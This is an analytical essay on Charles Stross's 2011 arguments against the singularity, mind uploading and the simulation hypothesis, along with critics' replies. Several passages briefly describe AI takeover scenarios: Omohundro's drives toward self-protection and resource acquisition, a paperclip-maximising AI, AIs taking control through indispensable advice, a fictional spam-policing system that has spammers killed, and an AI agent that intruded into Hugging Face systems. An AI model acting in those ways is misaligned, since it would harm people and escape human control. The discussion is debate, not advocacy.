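# Charles Stross's arguments against the technological singularity and mind uploading

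## The 2011 essay and the ideas it answers

"Three arguments against the singularity" is an essay that the British science fiction writer Charles Stross published on his blog, Charlie's Diary, in June 2011. The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans drive change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Stross thought it unlikely. In the same essay, which runs to fewer than two thousand words, he also challenged two ideas that usually accompany it: that people will one day copy their minds into computers and live there as software, and that we may already be living in a computer simulation. The essay attracted attention largely because the doubts came from Stross. It drew some four hundred comments, and the economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

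### Why Stross wrote it

Stross, born in 1964, worked as a pharmacist and then as a programmer before writing full time. *Charlie Stross* (Danaylov, 2011) introduces him as the "first code monkey" at a dot-com start-up. Since the early 1990s he had also taken part in the online discussions of the extropians, a largely libertarian branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. His story "Lobsters", written in 1998, grew out of the start-up job and became the opening of *Accelerando* (2005), a novel in nine linked parts that takes its characters through a singularity. *Stross, Charles*, an entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, calls the novel the genre's fullest attempt to depict what a singularity would do to human life. *Humanity 2.0* (2007), a review in The American Interest, calls it the quintessential novel of its kind.

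Many readers took the book for advocacy. Danaylov credits it with helping to inspire his blog and podcast about the singularity. Stross got email from people who assumed he was "some kind of fire-breathing extropian zealot" and expected him to believe in "the rapture of the nerds", the novelist Ken MacLeod's mocking name for the singularity. He found this mildly distressing and answered, in short, that "Santa Claus doesn't exist."

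In remarks that Canavan (2008) reposted, Stross was already complaining that other novelists had misunderstood the singularity and were using it as "magic pixie dust that could do anything", so the 2011 essay was not a change of heart. In May 2026, writing as cstross on the forum Hacker News, he told readers never to let anyone call *Accelerando* "techno-optimistic or pro-AI", because by the end of the book humanity is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories in the keeping of "something arguably not alive". That comment makes clear that he sees the novel's future as grim, but not whether he thought it was likely. He took up that question in the 2011 essay.

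Stross gave some less lofty motives in the comments under the essay. He was "deathly tired of the cheerleader squad" who kept asking him how soon they could upload themselves, and he liked to attack ideas to see if he could break them. He also had a novel coming out in just under two weeks, and he invited readers to "derive the obvious conclusion". These motives don't weaken his arguments, but they are a reason not to read every sentence of the essay as a careful forecast.

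Stross also distanced himself from the extropians' politics. In a bracketed aside, he wrote that he was definitely not a libertarian, because economic libertarianism treats people as the rational actors of nineteenth-century classical economics, and that putting it into practice would produce either failure or "post-industrial feudalism". Hanson, who describes himself as a libertarian-leaning economist, replied in one line of his Overcoming Bias post *Stross on Singularity* that classical economics does simplify greatly, but that this "says little on the pleasantness of libertarian policies". The aside has no bearing on the three arguments, but it took up a large part of the comment thread under Stross's essay until he announced that he would delete further posts on the subject.

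### The three ideas he took as read

Stross told readers unfamiliar with the work of Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom to read it before continuing.

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, developed the version of the singularity that Stross had in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He drew on a process that I. J. Good had described in the 1960s. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Vinge expected each round to take less time than the last. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. A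 singularity in which an AI uses it to go from roughly human ability to far beyond in a very short time is called a hard takeoff, and Vinge could imagine the decisive change taking a month or two, or even a day or two. He borrowed the word "singularity" because he thought that past this point people would have to throw away their existing models of the world. He also thought nobody could stop it, because any government that banned such machines would only ensure that "someone else will get them first".

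Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the idea of mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, where it would run as software. In his best-known procedure, as a commenter on Stross's essay explained it, a surgeon would replace a tiny piece of the working brain with an artificial part that behaves identically, and repeat this until no original tissue remained. The person should notice nothing at any step, and by the end the whole mind would be in hardware whose state a computer can record. Moravec chose small steps to address the worry that a copy made all at once might be a new person who merely remembers being the old one.

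Bostrom, a philosopher, proposed the simulation argument. He supposes that some civilisations survive long enough to command enormous computing power, and that they use a little of it to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, with conscious people inside. The simulated people would soon far outnumber those who lived in the original history, so anyone who could not tell which kind of person they were should conclude that they were probably simulated. Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they reach that stage, the survivors almost never run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one.

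Uploading and the simulation argument both assume that a mind is a process a computer could run, and Stross grants this. He wrote that uploading is "not obviously impossible" unless one believes in a crude split between mind and body. When a commenter objected that a simulated person is no more real than a cartoon character, Stross told him he had misunderstood the argument "at a very low level". Moravec's writing had first drawn Stross to transhumanism. So he disagreed with the singularity's enthusiasts about what is likely, and hardly at all about what is possible in principle.

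### What Stross claimed

Stross opens the essay's case by conceding that he cannot prove that there will be no hard takeoff, that uploading won't work, or that we are or are not living in a simulation. To do so, he would have to show that some highly complex activity is impossible when "nobody has really attempted" it yet. He instead offers guesses about likelihood, and he thinks "the prospects aren't good". He argues that people have little use for a machine with human drives and motives of its own, that uploading would start religious conflict and strand minds without the bodies they evolved to have, and that nobody inside a simulation could test whether they were in one.

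He concludes from these guesses that the three ideas give a person little help in building a good life. So, "while not ruling them out", he thinks it unwise to live on the assumption that they will arrive in his lifetime. He was 46 when he wrote this and had perhaps forty years left, which covered the rest of Vinge's window.

This is the essay's weak thesis, which is advice about how to live under uncertainty. Even someone who put the chance of a singularity by 2050 at one in five could consistently accept it, for the same reason that it would be foolish to start spending an inheritance one had only a one-in-five chance of receiving.

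Just before that advice, Stross makes a much bolder claim, that we are not going to see a hard takeoff, a slow one, or "any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst". He does not qualify this with "probably" or give a date. He says we will instead get machines that attend more and more closely to our needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". A slow takeoff in 2090 would refute this strong thesis but not the weak one.

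Stross moved between the two. One commenter wrote that he had planned to disagree at length until he reached the practical conclusion, which he had to accept. Stross replied: "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen." This is hard to reconcile with the essay's flat forecast, because anyone who holds the strong thesis is convinced that it won't happen. Either he overstated his view in the essay or he conceded too much in the comment. The first is more likely. The forecast was probably one of the guesses he had announced at the start, and he left out the hedge because it sounded better that way. If so, Stross thought the strong thesis was probably true but was prepared to defend only the weak one.

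The strong version of Stross's thesis, which forecasts no takeoff of any kind, was the one others quoted. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity*, dated 22 June 2011, put the forecast at the head of a long extract that ended just before the practical conclusion. Hanson quoted both and was puzzled. He called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument" and said Stross had made it plain that he did not want to be associated with singularity fans, but not that he "actually disagrees much" with the thoughtful ones. A commenter at Overcoming Bias thought the disagreement was obvious, since Stross put both human-equivalent AI and uploaded minds well beyond the foreseeable future. Hanson's complaint is fair to the weak thesis, which he could have accepted himself, but not to the strong one, since a person who expects no takeoff of any kind plainly disagrees with people who expect one.

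The weak thesis may be so modest that it hardly matters. One of Stross's own commenters asked what living on the assumption of a singularity would look like, and said that believing in it had not meaningfully changed his life, beyond giving him an optimistic outlook and some blogs to read. But Stross did have a type of person in mind. He joked that the singularity's fans would be more likely to live to see it if they paid more attention to "meatsack maintenance", meaning their health. A reader at Overcoming Bias also quoted him as calling cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, "faith-based". The weak thesis is sound advice for someone who neglects the present because they expect to be rescued. Such people were probably a small part of his audience, though they may have sent him much of his mail.

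The weak thesis has much less force against people who worry about AI. A small chance of catastrophe can justify a good deal of preparation, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect to have. Early in the thread, a commenter made a version of this argument to Stross, saying he had never supposed that Stross believed in a hard takeoff, but that people had to examine AI because it was a possible threat to human survival. The weak thesis doesn't rebut this argument. Stross needs the strong thesis to dismiss the worry, and he did use it for that purpose, writing that "we're only at risk of disaster if we harbour self-destructive impulses". Such a reassuring claim needs far better support than advice not to count on a singularity.

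Even the strong thesis is narrower than the essay's title, because it rules out only an intelligence explosion driven by AI. Vinge had listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that becomes conscious and more intelligent than its makers, large networks that become conscious together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He suspected that building on human minds was "a much easier road" than pure AI. Stross didn't argue against that route in the essay, and in the comments he wrote that he was "all in favour of life prolongation and intelligence amplification". He also hoped that Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who wants to treat ageing as a repairable condition, would succeed. Stross thought de Grey's success would upend every human hierarchy within decades, and he called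 the result "a rather different kind of singularity".

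## Is human-equivalent AI unlikely?

Stross's forecast that there will be no AI takeoff, fast or slow, depends on one argument. He gave it in a few paragraphs of *Three arguments against the singularity* and didn't number the steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Superhuman AI, if it comes by the route Vinge described, will come in increments, by way of human-equivalent AI. This is Stross's term for a machine with the general abilities of a person.
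2. Human intelligence is a product of human physiology. Evolution kept it because it helped primates survive, and most of what helped primates survive is no use to a machine.
3. People who spend time and money on building a machine want work out of it. They will leave out the need for sleep, the laziness, the emotional instability and the volition, meaning motives and goals of its own.
4. Conscious software might have rights, and societies may restrict research that creates it.
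5. So human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and superhuman AI is unlikely with it.

Stross's argument that human-equivalent AI is unlikely is mostly about what people will choose to build. He doesn't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination, a robot housekeeper that watches sport all day, or an abandoned software project that sues him for maintenance. In a bracketed aside about rights, he also raises what he calls "huge show-stoppers": whether it would be murder to shut down a program that is in some sense conscious, and whether it would be genocide to evolve software towards consciousness, since the method discards most of what it breeds.

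### Birds, brains and eggs

The Forbes writer Alex Knapp sided with Stross within days. In *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011), he addressed Stross's arguments in turn, starting with AI, and commented on the backlash against them.

Knapp pointed out that nobody yet knew how a lot of human thinking works. He argued that it was therefore premature to talk of working around the difference between human and machine intelligence, because nobody could say how big it was. He attributed the recent victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show Jeopardy! mainly to its speed on the buzzer, and noted that it got worse as the questions got more abstract. He also thought grandmasters could still beat chess computers through better long-term strategy, but this was already out of date, since Deep Fritz had beaten the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in a match in 2006. Knapp expected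 ignorance about intelligence to hold AI back for centuries.

Michael Anissimov, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, replied that Knapp and Stross were both asking for a copy of the human brain. He wrote that nobody had to copy a bird to fly, a fish to build a submarine, or a horse to build a car, and that "intelligence is not mystically different."

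Anissimov's analogy shows that engineers don't need to copy the brain, but not that they have anything else to work from. The Wright brothers could do without feathers because they had measured lift in a wind tunnel. In 2011 the closest thing AI had to a comparable theory was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. One of Anissimov's critics said it was as far from a working machine as Turing's infinite tape is from a supercomputer. Knapp therefore had a fair point about 2011, but he undermined it by extending it over centuries.

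Stross made his own comparison with flight when answering a reader's emailed questions. Asking about runaway self-improvement, he wrote, was like asking in 1901, when people were still debating powered flight, about the chances of an ornithopter (a machine with flapping wings) that "will eventually lay eggs". He meant that the question rested on several assumptions, each of them probably false. But the comparison supports Anissimov's argument better than Stross's. Aeroplanes fly faster than any bird without laying eggs, and a machine can likewise far surpass us without having consciousness, sleep or bad moods.

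The same reader asked what would make Stross expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. He named a good functional simulation of a human neuron, together with a block-by-block working model of the brain and peripheral nervous system. Failing that, he said half-jokingly, a household robot that could clean a toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans would make him "start stocking up on canned goods and ammunition." His reason was that toilets differ in shape and material, and some have a rug on the tank or a pile of magazines that has to be put back afterwards, yet a person handles all this without thinking. Moravec had observed in the 1980s that the tasks people find trivial are often the hardest for machines.

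Developers took neither route, and instead trained large networks on enormous quantities of text and code. As of late 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long jobs with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly had guessed in December 2025 that AI might reach something like general intelligence for coding, text and video "while remaining a normal technology for embodied tasks". Eight months later, Pramod Chandrayan judged that this was broadly what had happened, in a Medium post excerpted in the reading list *August 2026 AI links* (2026). Stross was right that housework is hard to automate, but its automation was a poor warning sign because AI began doing desk work first.

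### What people would pay for

One commenter under Stross's essay, who signed himself Simon, didn't want to rely on any argument that "nobody will want to build an X" when X "sounds really cool". He said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a machine with its own motives tomorrow if they could. This is a good objection if such a machine is cheap. But frontier AI has turned out to cost billions of dollars, which half a dozen enthusiasts don't have, so Stross was right to ask what paying customers want.

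People may want something closer to a mind than Stross's housekeeper example suggests. When a commenter wrote that strong AI would be useless in a sex robot, someone who was probably Stross replied that a machine able to model its partner's unadmitted desires would have a large advantage. He added that a robot people could love was one of the less explored threats to the survival of the species. Stross would presumably say that such a machine needs to understand motives without having any, but it would still have to be extremely good at understanding people.

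The point about rights is weaker. One commenter answered the idea of an ethical moratorium with just "Meanwhile, in China..." Another imagined a company that answers its critics with a dozen studies proving its AI isn't conscious. Both assume that the rules would fail. But even if a ban on conscious software worked, it would give every developer a strong reason to build capable software that isn't conscious, so it would not prevent superhuman ability.

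The phrase "human-equivalent" causes trouble here because, as one of Stross's commenters noticed, it could mean a machine with a psychology like ours or just one that can do what we can do. Some members of the rationalist community had much the same complaint, that Stross and his commenters were confusing intelligence with consciousness. This community is a loose group of readers and writers around blogs like Hanson's, and many of them take the risks of superhuman AI seriously.

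Neither reading of "human-equivalent AI" makes every step of Stross's argument true. If the phrase covers consciousness and volition, it is quite plausible that nobody will pay for such AI and that regulators will disapprove of it. But then there is no reason to think that superhuman AI has to pass through that stage, since a machine could outdo people at chip design or chemistry without wanting anything for itself. If the phrase means ability alone, a route to superhuman ability probably does pass through human ability, but the lack of demand for moody, wilful machines doesn't make that stage unlikely, because people have always paid for ability.

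Stross can't consistently defend his position by arguing that the abilities require consciousness. He predicted machines that recognise our motives and take hints but have no will of their own, so he already thought that much ability doesn't require volition. Another commenter raised the possibility that language, taking hints, driving and chess might need a conscious mind, but added that machines had already done half of them without one. The agents of 2026 have greatly widened the gap between ability and volition, and their makers found buyers for a day's worth of programming without first having to settle whether the agents were conscious.

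Stross's argument also doesn't cover enhanced people. Kyle Munkittrick, responding to Stross for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, wanted a vision of the singularity that included people again. One of Stross's commenters pointed to an implant, reported that same month, that had improved memory in rats, and asked what would happen once surgeons could replace other parts of the brain. A person with such implants would already have volition, so nobody would have to want a machine that had it.

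This is why Hanson found the argument beside the point. In his reply at Overcoming Bias, he wrote that most thoughtful singularity fans would agree that people would design hand-coded AI to be solicitous and to avoid human failings. These fans wanted to know when such AI would appear, how fast it would improve, how quickly it would make the world economy grow, and whether one project would race ahead of everybody else or the whole economy would move together. The differences between an AI and a person have little bearing on these questions, so Hanson was right and the demand argument fails.

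### An AI whose self is its user

Stross had an idea about what to build instead, which he took from the Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder and used in his then-forthcoming novel "Rule 34". On this view, consciousness is a mechanism that models the internal states of a body, and in most people that body is their own. But some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an outside object, and others are convinced they are dead even though they are walking around. If the sense of identity can shift like this, perhaps a designer could choose where to direct it. An AI could then be made to locate its sense of self in the person it serves. It would feel that person's needs as its own and have no separate self to compete with them.

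Stross concluded that such an AI might harm its user by accident, but would be no more likely to do so deliberately "than you or I are to shoot ourselves in the head." He also concluded that it would be no more likely to bootstrap itself to a higher intelligence with different motives than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride off without you.

A commenter pointed out that people do shoot themselves, and that suicide is among the most common causes of death in young men. Another doubted that the AI would remain without a self of its own. Some evolutionary biologists think that self-awareness arose in people as a by-product of learning to model other minds, so an AI that got good enough at understanding its user might begin to understand itself. Both this argument and the proposed design are speculative. Stross seems to have been less reassured in the novel than in the essay, since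 the novel has a system built to police spam that ends up arranging the deaths of spammers.

A worse problem with the motorcycle comparison is that a hand doesn't plan, whereas the machine Stross describes must anticipate what its user needs and work out how to provide it. Rationalist critics cited "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which argues that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because all three help it reach the goal. An AI that regards its user's illness as its own will look for a treatment, and it will find one sooner if it is smarter, so it has a reason to improve itself even if it doesn't care about itself for its own sake.

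Omohundro's argument is about what a capable planner would have reason to do. It doesn't prove that every useful machine plans that far ahead, and a designer could try to limit how far ahead a machine plans. But somebody would have to invent that separate safety measure and get it right, because centring the machine's self on its user doesn't limit its planning.

Stross also assumed that designers can decide what a machine wants. One of his commenters called getting an AI not to want harm "the most important problem facing us". A smart AI would work out its intermediate goals from its basic one, and if the basic goal didn't imply keeping people alive, the AI might achieve it better by leaving no atoms for them. Another commenter gave the example of an AI whose basic goal is to make paper clips, which couldn't question that goal from within, however silly it was, and would defend it. Schroeder's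 design doesn't escape this problem, because a machine that takes its user's needs as its own still has to be right about what those needs are.

### How fast a machine could improve itself

Hanson also doubted the singularity, but for a different reason. His post "The Betterness Explosion" appeared on the same day as Stross's essay, and Stross added a link to it, calling the coincidence "Steam Engine day". In this parody, Hanson imagines somebody who discovers a grand theory of betterness, uses it to make himself better at everything, including betterness theory, and so improves without limit. The idea is silly because "better" covers thousands of unrelated improvements, and no single theory delivers them all. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" might likewise be a label for many separate mental skills. If so, a machine would have to improve them piece by piece, the way the rest of the economy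 improves.

The novelist Ramez Naam took up the question in February 2014 as a guest on Stross's blog. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) excerpts and endorses his first post, "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears". In that post, Naam observed that people had begun to use the word "singularity" in a weaker sense, but he thought no kind of singularity was near. He argued partly from Stross's own point about incentives, that companies can make plenty of money from a car that drives well but very little from one with its own opinions. This argument has the same weakness as Stross's version. Naam's second post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", makes the better argument that each improvement in intelligence may be harder to find than the one before.

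How quickly a machine can improve itself depends on how much work each improvement takes. Suppose a machine does design work at a rate proportional to its ability. If every further unit of ability takes the same amount of work, ability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If the work per unit rises in proportion to the ability already reached, it cancels out the machine's growing speed, and ability grows at a constant rate. If the work per unit rises with the square of ability, progress keeps slowing down. Vinge's decisive change within a day or two therefore requires either a very short doubling time from the start or improvements that take less work as the machine gets smarter.

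Naam's argument is much stronger than Stross's because it doesn't depend on what the machine wants. A perfectly obedient AI would face the same rising difficulty. But the argument only works against a hard takeoff. Steady growth over thirty years could still take machines far beyond us, and Stross had ruled out a slow takeoff as well. William Hertling, another novelist, replied to Naam that the singularity was still closer than it appeared. He was careful not to say that Naam was wrong. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows well.

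People who build AI may disagree on the same question. *August 2026 AI links* excerpts an essay by Alberto Romero, who writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are betting on coding agents that can program better AI systems. He hypothesizes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind doubts this will lead to general intelligence. On Romero's account, Hassabis thinks that the weaknesses of today's agents, such as their unreliability, would remain in their self-improved versions, and that an AI also needs to understand and simulate the physical world. Like Naam's argument, this one is about the difficulty of the work and doesn't depend on the machine's goals.

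### Machines without bodies

Stross described the products of the 2020s rather well. Four months before Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone, he wrote that people wanted computers that could take hints "rather than requiring instructions enumerated in mind-numbingly tedious detail". Chatbots fit that description when they respond to a vague request with roughly what the user meant.

Stross was too quick to assume that an AI built to serve people can't end up in charge. One of his commenters expected AIs to take over by giving increasingly good advice, because people who follow it tend to succeed and those who ignore it tend to fail. This scenario requires only that the AIs are useful and that people compete with each other, not that the AIs want power.

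Stross remains sceptical of machine minds. In "On the non-use of AI in my writing process", a post that *August 2026 AI links* quotes under 1 August 2026, he sees "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience". He calls these large language models, the systems behind chatbots, word-association mechanisms with no embodiment and no way of connecting the text they handle to real-world phenomena. His 2011 remarks on physiology also relied on the idea that human thought depends on having a body and living in a physical environment. He says people are easily fooled because our ancestors did well to assume that lions were nearby when they saw lion droppings, and we still look for a mind behind any text, as Joseph Weizenbaum found in the 1960s with his simple chatbot ELIZA.

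That is a reasonable account of why fluent text is poor evidence of feeling. The claim that these systems can't connect words to the world is weaker, now that many of them take in images and agents can run the code they write and see whether it works. Stross is denying sentience here, and the lack of a body has not stopped language models from doing a programmer's work. They can also do harm. The same reading list excerpts an essay on an AI agent that got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its writer agrees with Stross that there was "no mind" behind the intrusion, and says the agent blindly tried one command after another, at machine speed, until something worked.

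## Uploaded minds and simulated worlds

Stross allowed that mind uploading might work. He based his case against it on two other claims, predicting that religious people would fight it and doubting that an uploaded person would get much use out of it.

### Is an upload the real thing?

Some commenters under *Three arguments against the singularity* thought Stross had conceded too much. They argued that a simulation is a depiction, like a painting or a photograph, so a simulated brain is no more a brain than the words "your brain" are. Stross replied that the operating system Linux can run inside a program that imitates an old 486 chip in a web browser. It still does what Linux does, so nobody would call it a picture of Linux. A simulated mind would likewise be "effectively the real thing", he wrote, insofar as the real thing is "a state machine of some sort", meaning a system whose next state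 follows by rule from its present state and inputs.

The comparison with Linux shows only that if the brain computes, a copy of the computation is more than a picture. Linux was a program to begin with, but as one commenter pointed out, it is still an open question whether what the brain does is computation at all.

*Why Uploading is Impossible*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist who teaches philosophy at Millsaps College. Hopkins argues that uploading would not preserve personal identity, and that people who hope to move into a computer treat the mind as the equivalent of a soul, which contradicts their materialism. The Linux comparison doesn't answer Hopkins, because nobody cares whether two copies of Linux are the same individual. But Stross didn't need to answer this objection, since people could fight over uploads, or find them useless, even if uploading didn't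 preserve identity.

### The soul dilemma

Stross wrote that uploading "implicitly refutes" the doctrine of an immortal soul, and explained his reasoning when a commenter couldn't see how. If there is an immortal soul, he argued, then either the upload lacks one and is a zombie that merely behaves like the original person, or the soul has gone into the computer with the mind and is stuck there, cut off from God. Believers would see the first as killing, as many of them see abortion, and the second as blasphemy. If there is no such soul, and all that matters is the connectome, the wiring diagram of the brain's neurons, then the dead whose brains have rotted have ceased to exist, and believers lose their parents and friends as well as their own hope of heaven.

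Several religious readers were not persuaded. One commenter noted that an omnipotent God could presumably reach a soul in a computer, and others asked why a computer would be a worse prison than a body. A Christian suggested that the soul might go wherever the consciousness goes. Another believer thought Christianity could cope with intelligent beings that had no soul, since theologians had long discussed dwarfs and other mythical creatures in those terms. Some Christians have never believed in a naturally immortal soul and expect God to rebuild the dead on Judgment Day.

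These replies show that "refutes" is too strong. A working upload would talk and remember like the original whether or not it had a soul, so a believer could watch one for years without seeing anything that contradicted the doctrine. But Stross was also predicting how believers in general would react, and an answer that satisfies theologians may not satisfy their congregations. One Christian commenter was nearly certain that "the cheeks in the seats" would object even if the thinkers didn't. The believer who had mentioned dwarfs expected every possible position to find supporters and thought there would probably be some violence.

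Rationalist critics called the prediction parochial, because China, Japan and South Korea are largely secular and could develop the technology themselves. Someone replied that South Korea has many Christians. The discussion also covered two precedents, the spread of gay marriage despite religious opposition and the occasional violence of abortion's opponents. Both suggest that religious opposition can make politics bitter and delay a change in some places without stopping it everywhere. Stross's own forecast also implies that uploading would not be stopped, since he predicted "a holy war to end holy wars" before it became widespread and said that it would overturn religions.

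### Bodies, biophilia and dolphins

Stross's better argument, about what life would be like for an upload, starts from embodiment, which he had also used against human-equivalent AI. Evolution shaped our minds for bodies in a biological environment, and he warned against ignoring the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis, which proposes that people have an inborn tendency to seek contact with other living things. Stross therefore suspected that the hardest part of uploading would be the body and its interactions with its surroundings. He granted that uploading would let us try the "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like. But he thought biophilia would keep pulling us back to the real world, "or to simulations indistinguishable from it".

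Those last few words undermine much of the argument. If a good enough simulation satisfies biophilia, an upload can have its woods and dogs in software. Designers would have to build that simulation, but once they had, biophilia would be no reason to think that uploads would live badly.

Moravec (1992) had already planned for uploads to need a simulated body and surroundings. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he observed that people in a sensory deprivation tank start to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and concluded that a person might exist without a physical body but never without the illusion of one. He estimated that a brain would fit into 10¹⁵ bits and supposed that a simulated body and its surroundings might take a thousand times as much. On those figures, the mind makes up only about a tenth of one percent of the upload. That fits Stross's suspicion that most of the work lies in simulating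 the body and its surroundings, though storage is a poor measure of difficulty, since scenery can take a lot of storage and still be easy to produce.

Stross took his picture of an upload's prospects from the same essay. Moravec imagines that most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network, in which programs and uploaded people sell their work to pay for memory and processing time. Programs that originated there handle data directly. An upload has to pay to have everything translated into things a person can see or touch, with other programs appearing as animals, for example, and accounts as piles of gold. Moravec likens the upload to a heavily suited diver trudging along the seabed while "acrobatic dolphins" swim around him.

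Stross ended his quotation where Moravec says that many uploads would feel an economic incentive to streamline themselves. In the next paragraph, Moravec says they would first drop the simulated body and keep only the details they actually notice. Then they might buy replacements for their innermost mental processes from the AIs, one at a time, until the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Stross thought uploads could make little use of their new home, but Moravec thought they would be under pressure to change until they fitted it. That would not comfort somebody who wants to live forever as a recognisable human being, but it does mean that the uploads' clumsiness need not be permanent.

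The quotation also fits badly with Stross's forecast about AI. Moravec's uploads struggle because they compete with programs that are at least as clever as people and that earn and spend money for themselves. Stross thought hardly anyone would want to build such programs. He predicted a future full of machines that do what people want and have no goals of their own, so an upload would have few such competitors.

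### Could uploads compete?

One rationalist critic called Stross's concept of uploading very primitive. The critic argued that anyone able to upload a brain could also simulate a body for it, and that an upload that wanted to compete with AIs could retrain its senses to take in data directly. People can already do a little of this. Experimenters have fed visual information to volunteers through the tongue, and some came to experience it as images.

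But the same critic assumed that biological limits wouldn't restrict how far a digital brain could rewire itself, and that doesn't follow. A faithful copy would start with all the limits of the original. Someone would have to know how to remove them, and it may be possible to copy a brain without understanding it well enough to do so. Stross raised this difficulty in the comments, where he suspected that the brain may be too closely adapted to being "the operating system for a shaved plains ape" to tweak easily.

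Another commenter thought Stross had completely missed the appeal of uploading. Uploads with backups would be close to immortal, and they could return to the physical world in robot bodies. A society could also make many copies of one willing doctor instead of training new ones. These benefits wouldn't depend on uploads being better than AIs at processing data.

Hanson accepted that simple, unmodified uploads would probably be outcompeted in the long run. But he objected on Overcoming Bias that one can infer little from this about whether uploads will come before powerful hand-coded AI, how long nearly unmodified uploads would dominate, or how far from human the most competitive creatures would be.

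Hanson later wrote a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), about a world in which uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations), come first. Ems are cheap to copy, so there are soon trillions of them working for near-subsistence wages, and the economy doubles every month or faster. Biological humans live as rich retirees. In a June 2016 exchange on Econlib with the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson put the length of this era at "a year or two" of human time. Ems run so fast that they would experience millennia in a single human year, so uploads could have a long history of their own even if they were uncompetitive in the long run.

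Caplan didn't believe the growth figures. He argued that an economy that doubles every month has to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that ems would cause such growth. Hanson answered that people could have used the same reasoning to rule out the earlier jumps to farming and to industry. Caplan also doubted that the retirees would be safe. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing the humans' property, the risk would be around 40% per human year, because so many generations would pass in that time.

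Hanson makes a sound logical point against Stross, but his own scenario now looks less likely because AI seems to be arriving before emulated minds. AI agents already do paid programming work, while nobody has emulated even a fly.

### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of cortex

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out.

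By this standard the field is at an early stage. Researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the same resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But wiring alone doesn't reveal how neurons behave, and no method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

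Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (September 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research centre HHMI Janelia, Google and other partners. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons. Software engineers immediately got it to run the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

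Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined several of these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The virtual fly that seemed to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. The map records how many connections run from one neuron to another but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. Anyone simulating the fly has to guess these values, fit them, or take them from other studies.

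Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulation reproduces an animal's brain. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes an experiment that joined a roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly body. An artificial neural network learned to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The hybrid walked very realistically, but Tuthill calls it "biologically meaningless". A worm has no legs, so the trained network must have supplied most of the control needed for walking.

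This work gives mixed support to Stross's guess that the body would be the hardest part. Researchers already have two open-source models of the whole fly body but no faithful model of the fly's brain, so for flies the mind looks harder. But they still can't fully describe how the nervous system and the body connect, which is part of what Stross meant. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave open whether a faithful emulation has to include the entire body. Research on flies also can't show whether a person would find simulated surroundings bearable.

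### How many simulated ancestors?

Stross granted that a mind could run on a computer, so he had to challenge a different part of the simulation argument. He had a "sneaking suspicion" that anyone able to simulate their ancestors wouldn't focus on ancestors as primitive as us.

The formula in Bostrom (2003), *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, makes it possible to test that suspicion. In a simplified form, let f be the share of civilisations at our level that go on to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of those civilisations runs. For every original history there are then, on average, fN simulated ones. If a simulated history contains about as many people as an original one, the share of all people who are simulated is

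fN / (fN + 1)

Suppose Stross is nearly right and only one civilisation in a million runs simulations (f), but each of those runs a billion (N). Then fN is 1,000, and the simulated share of people is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Most people are unsimulated only if fN is below one, so with N at a billion, fewer than one civilisation in a billion could run simulations.

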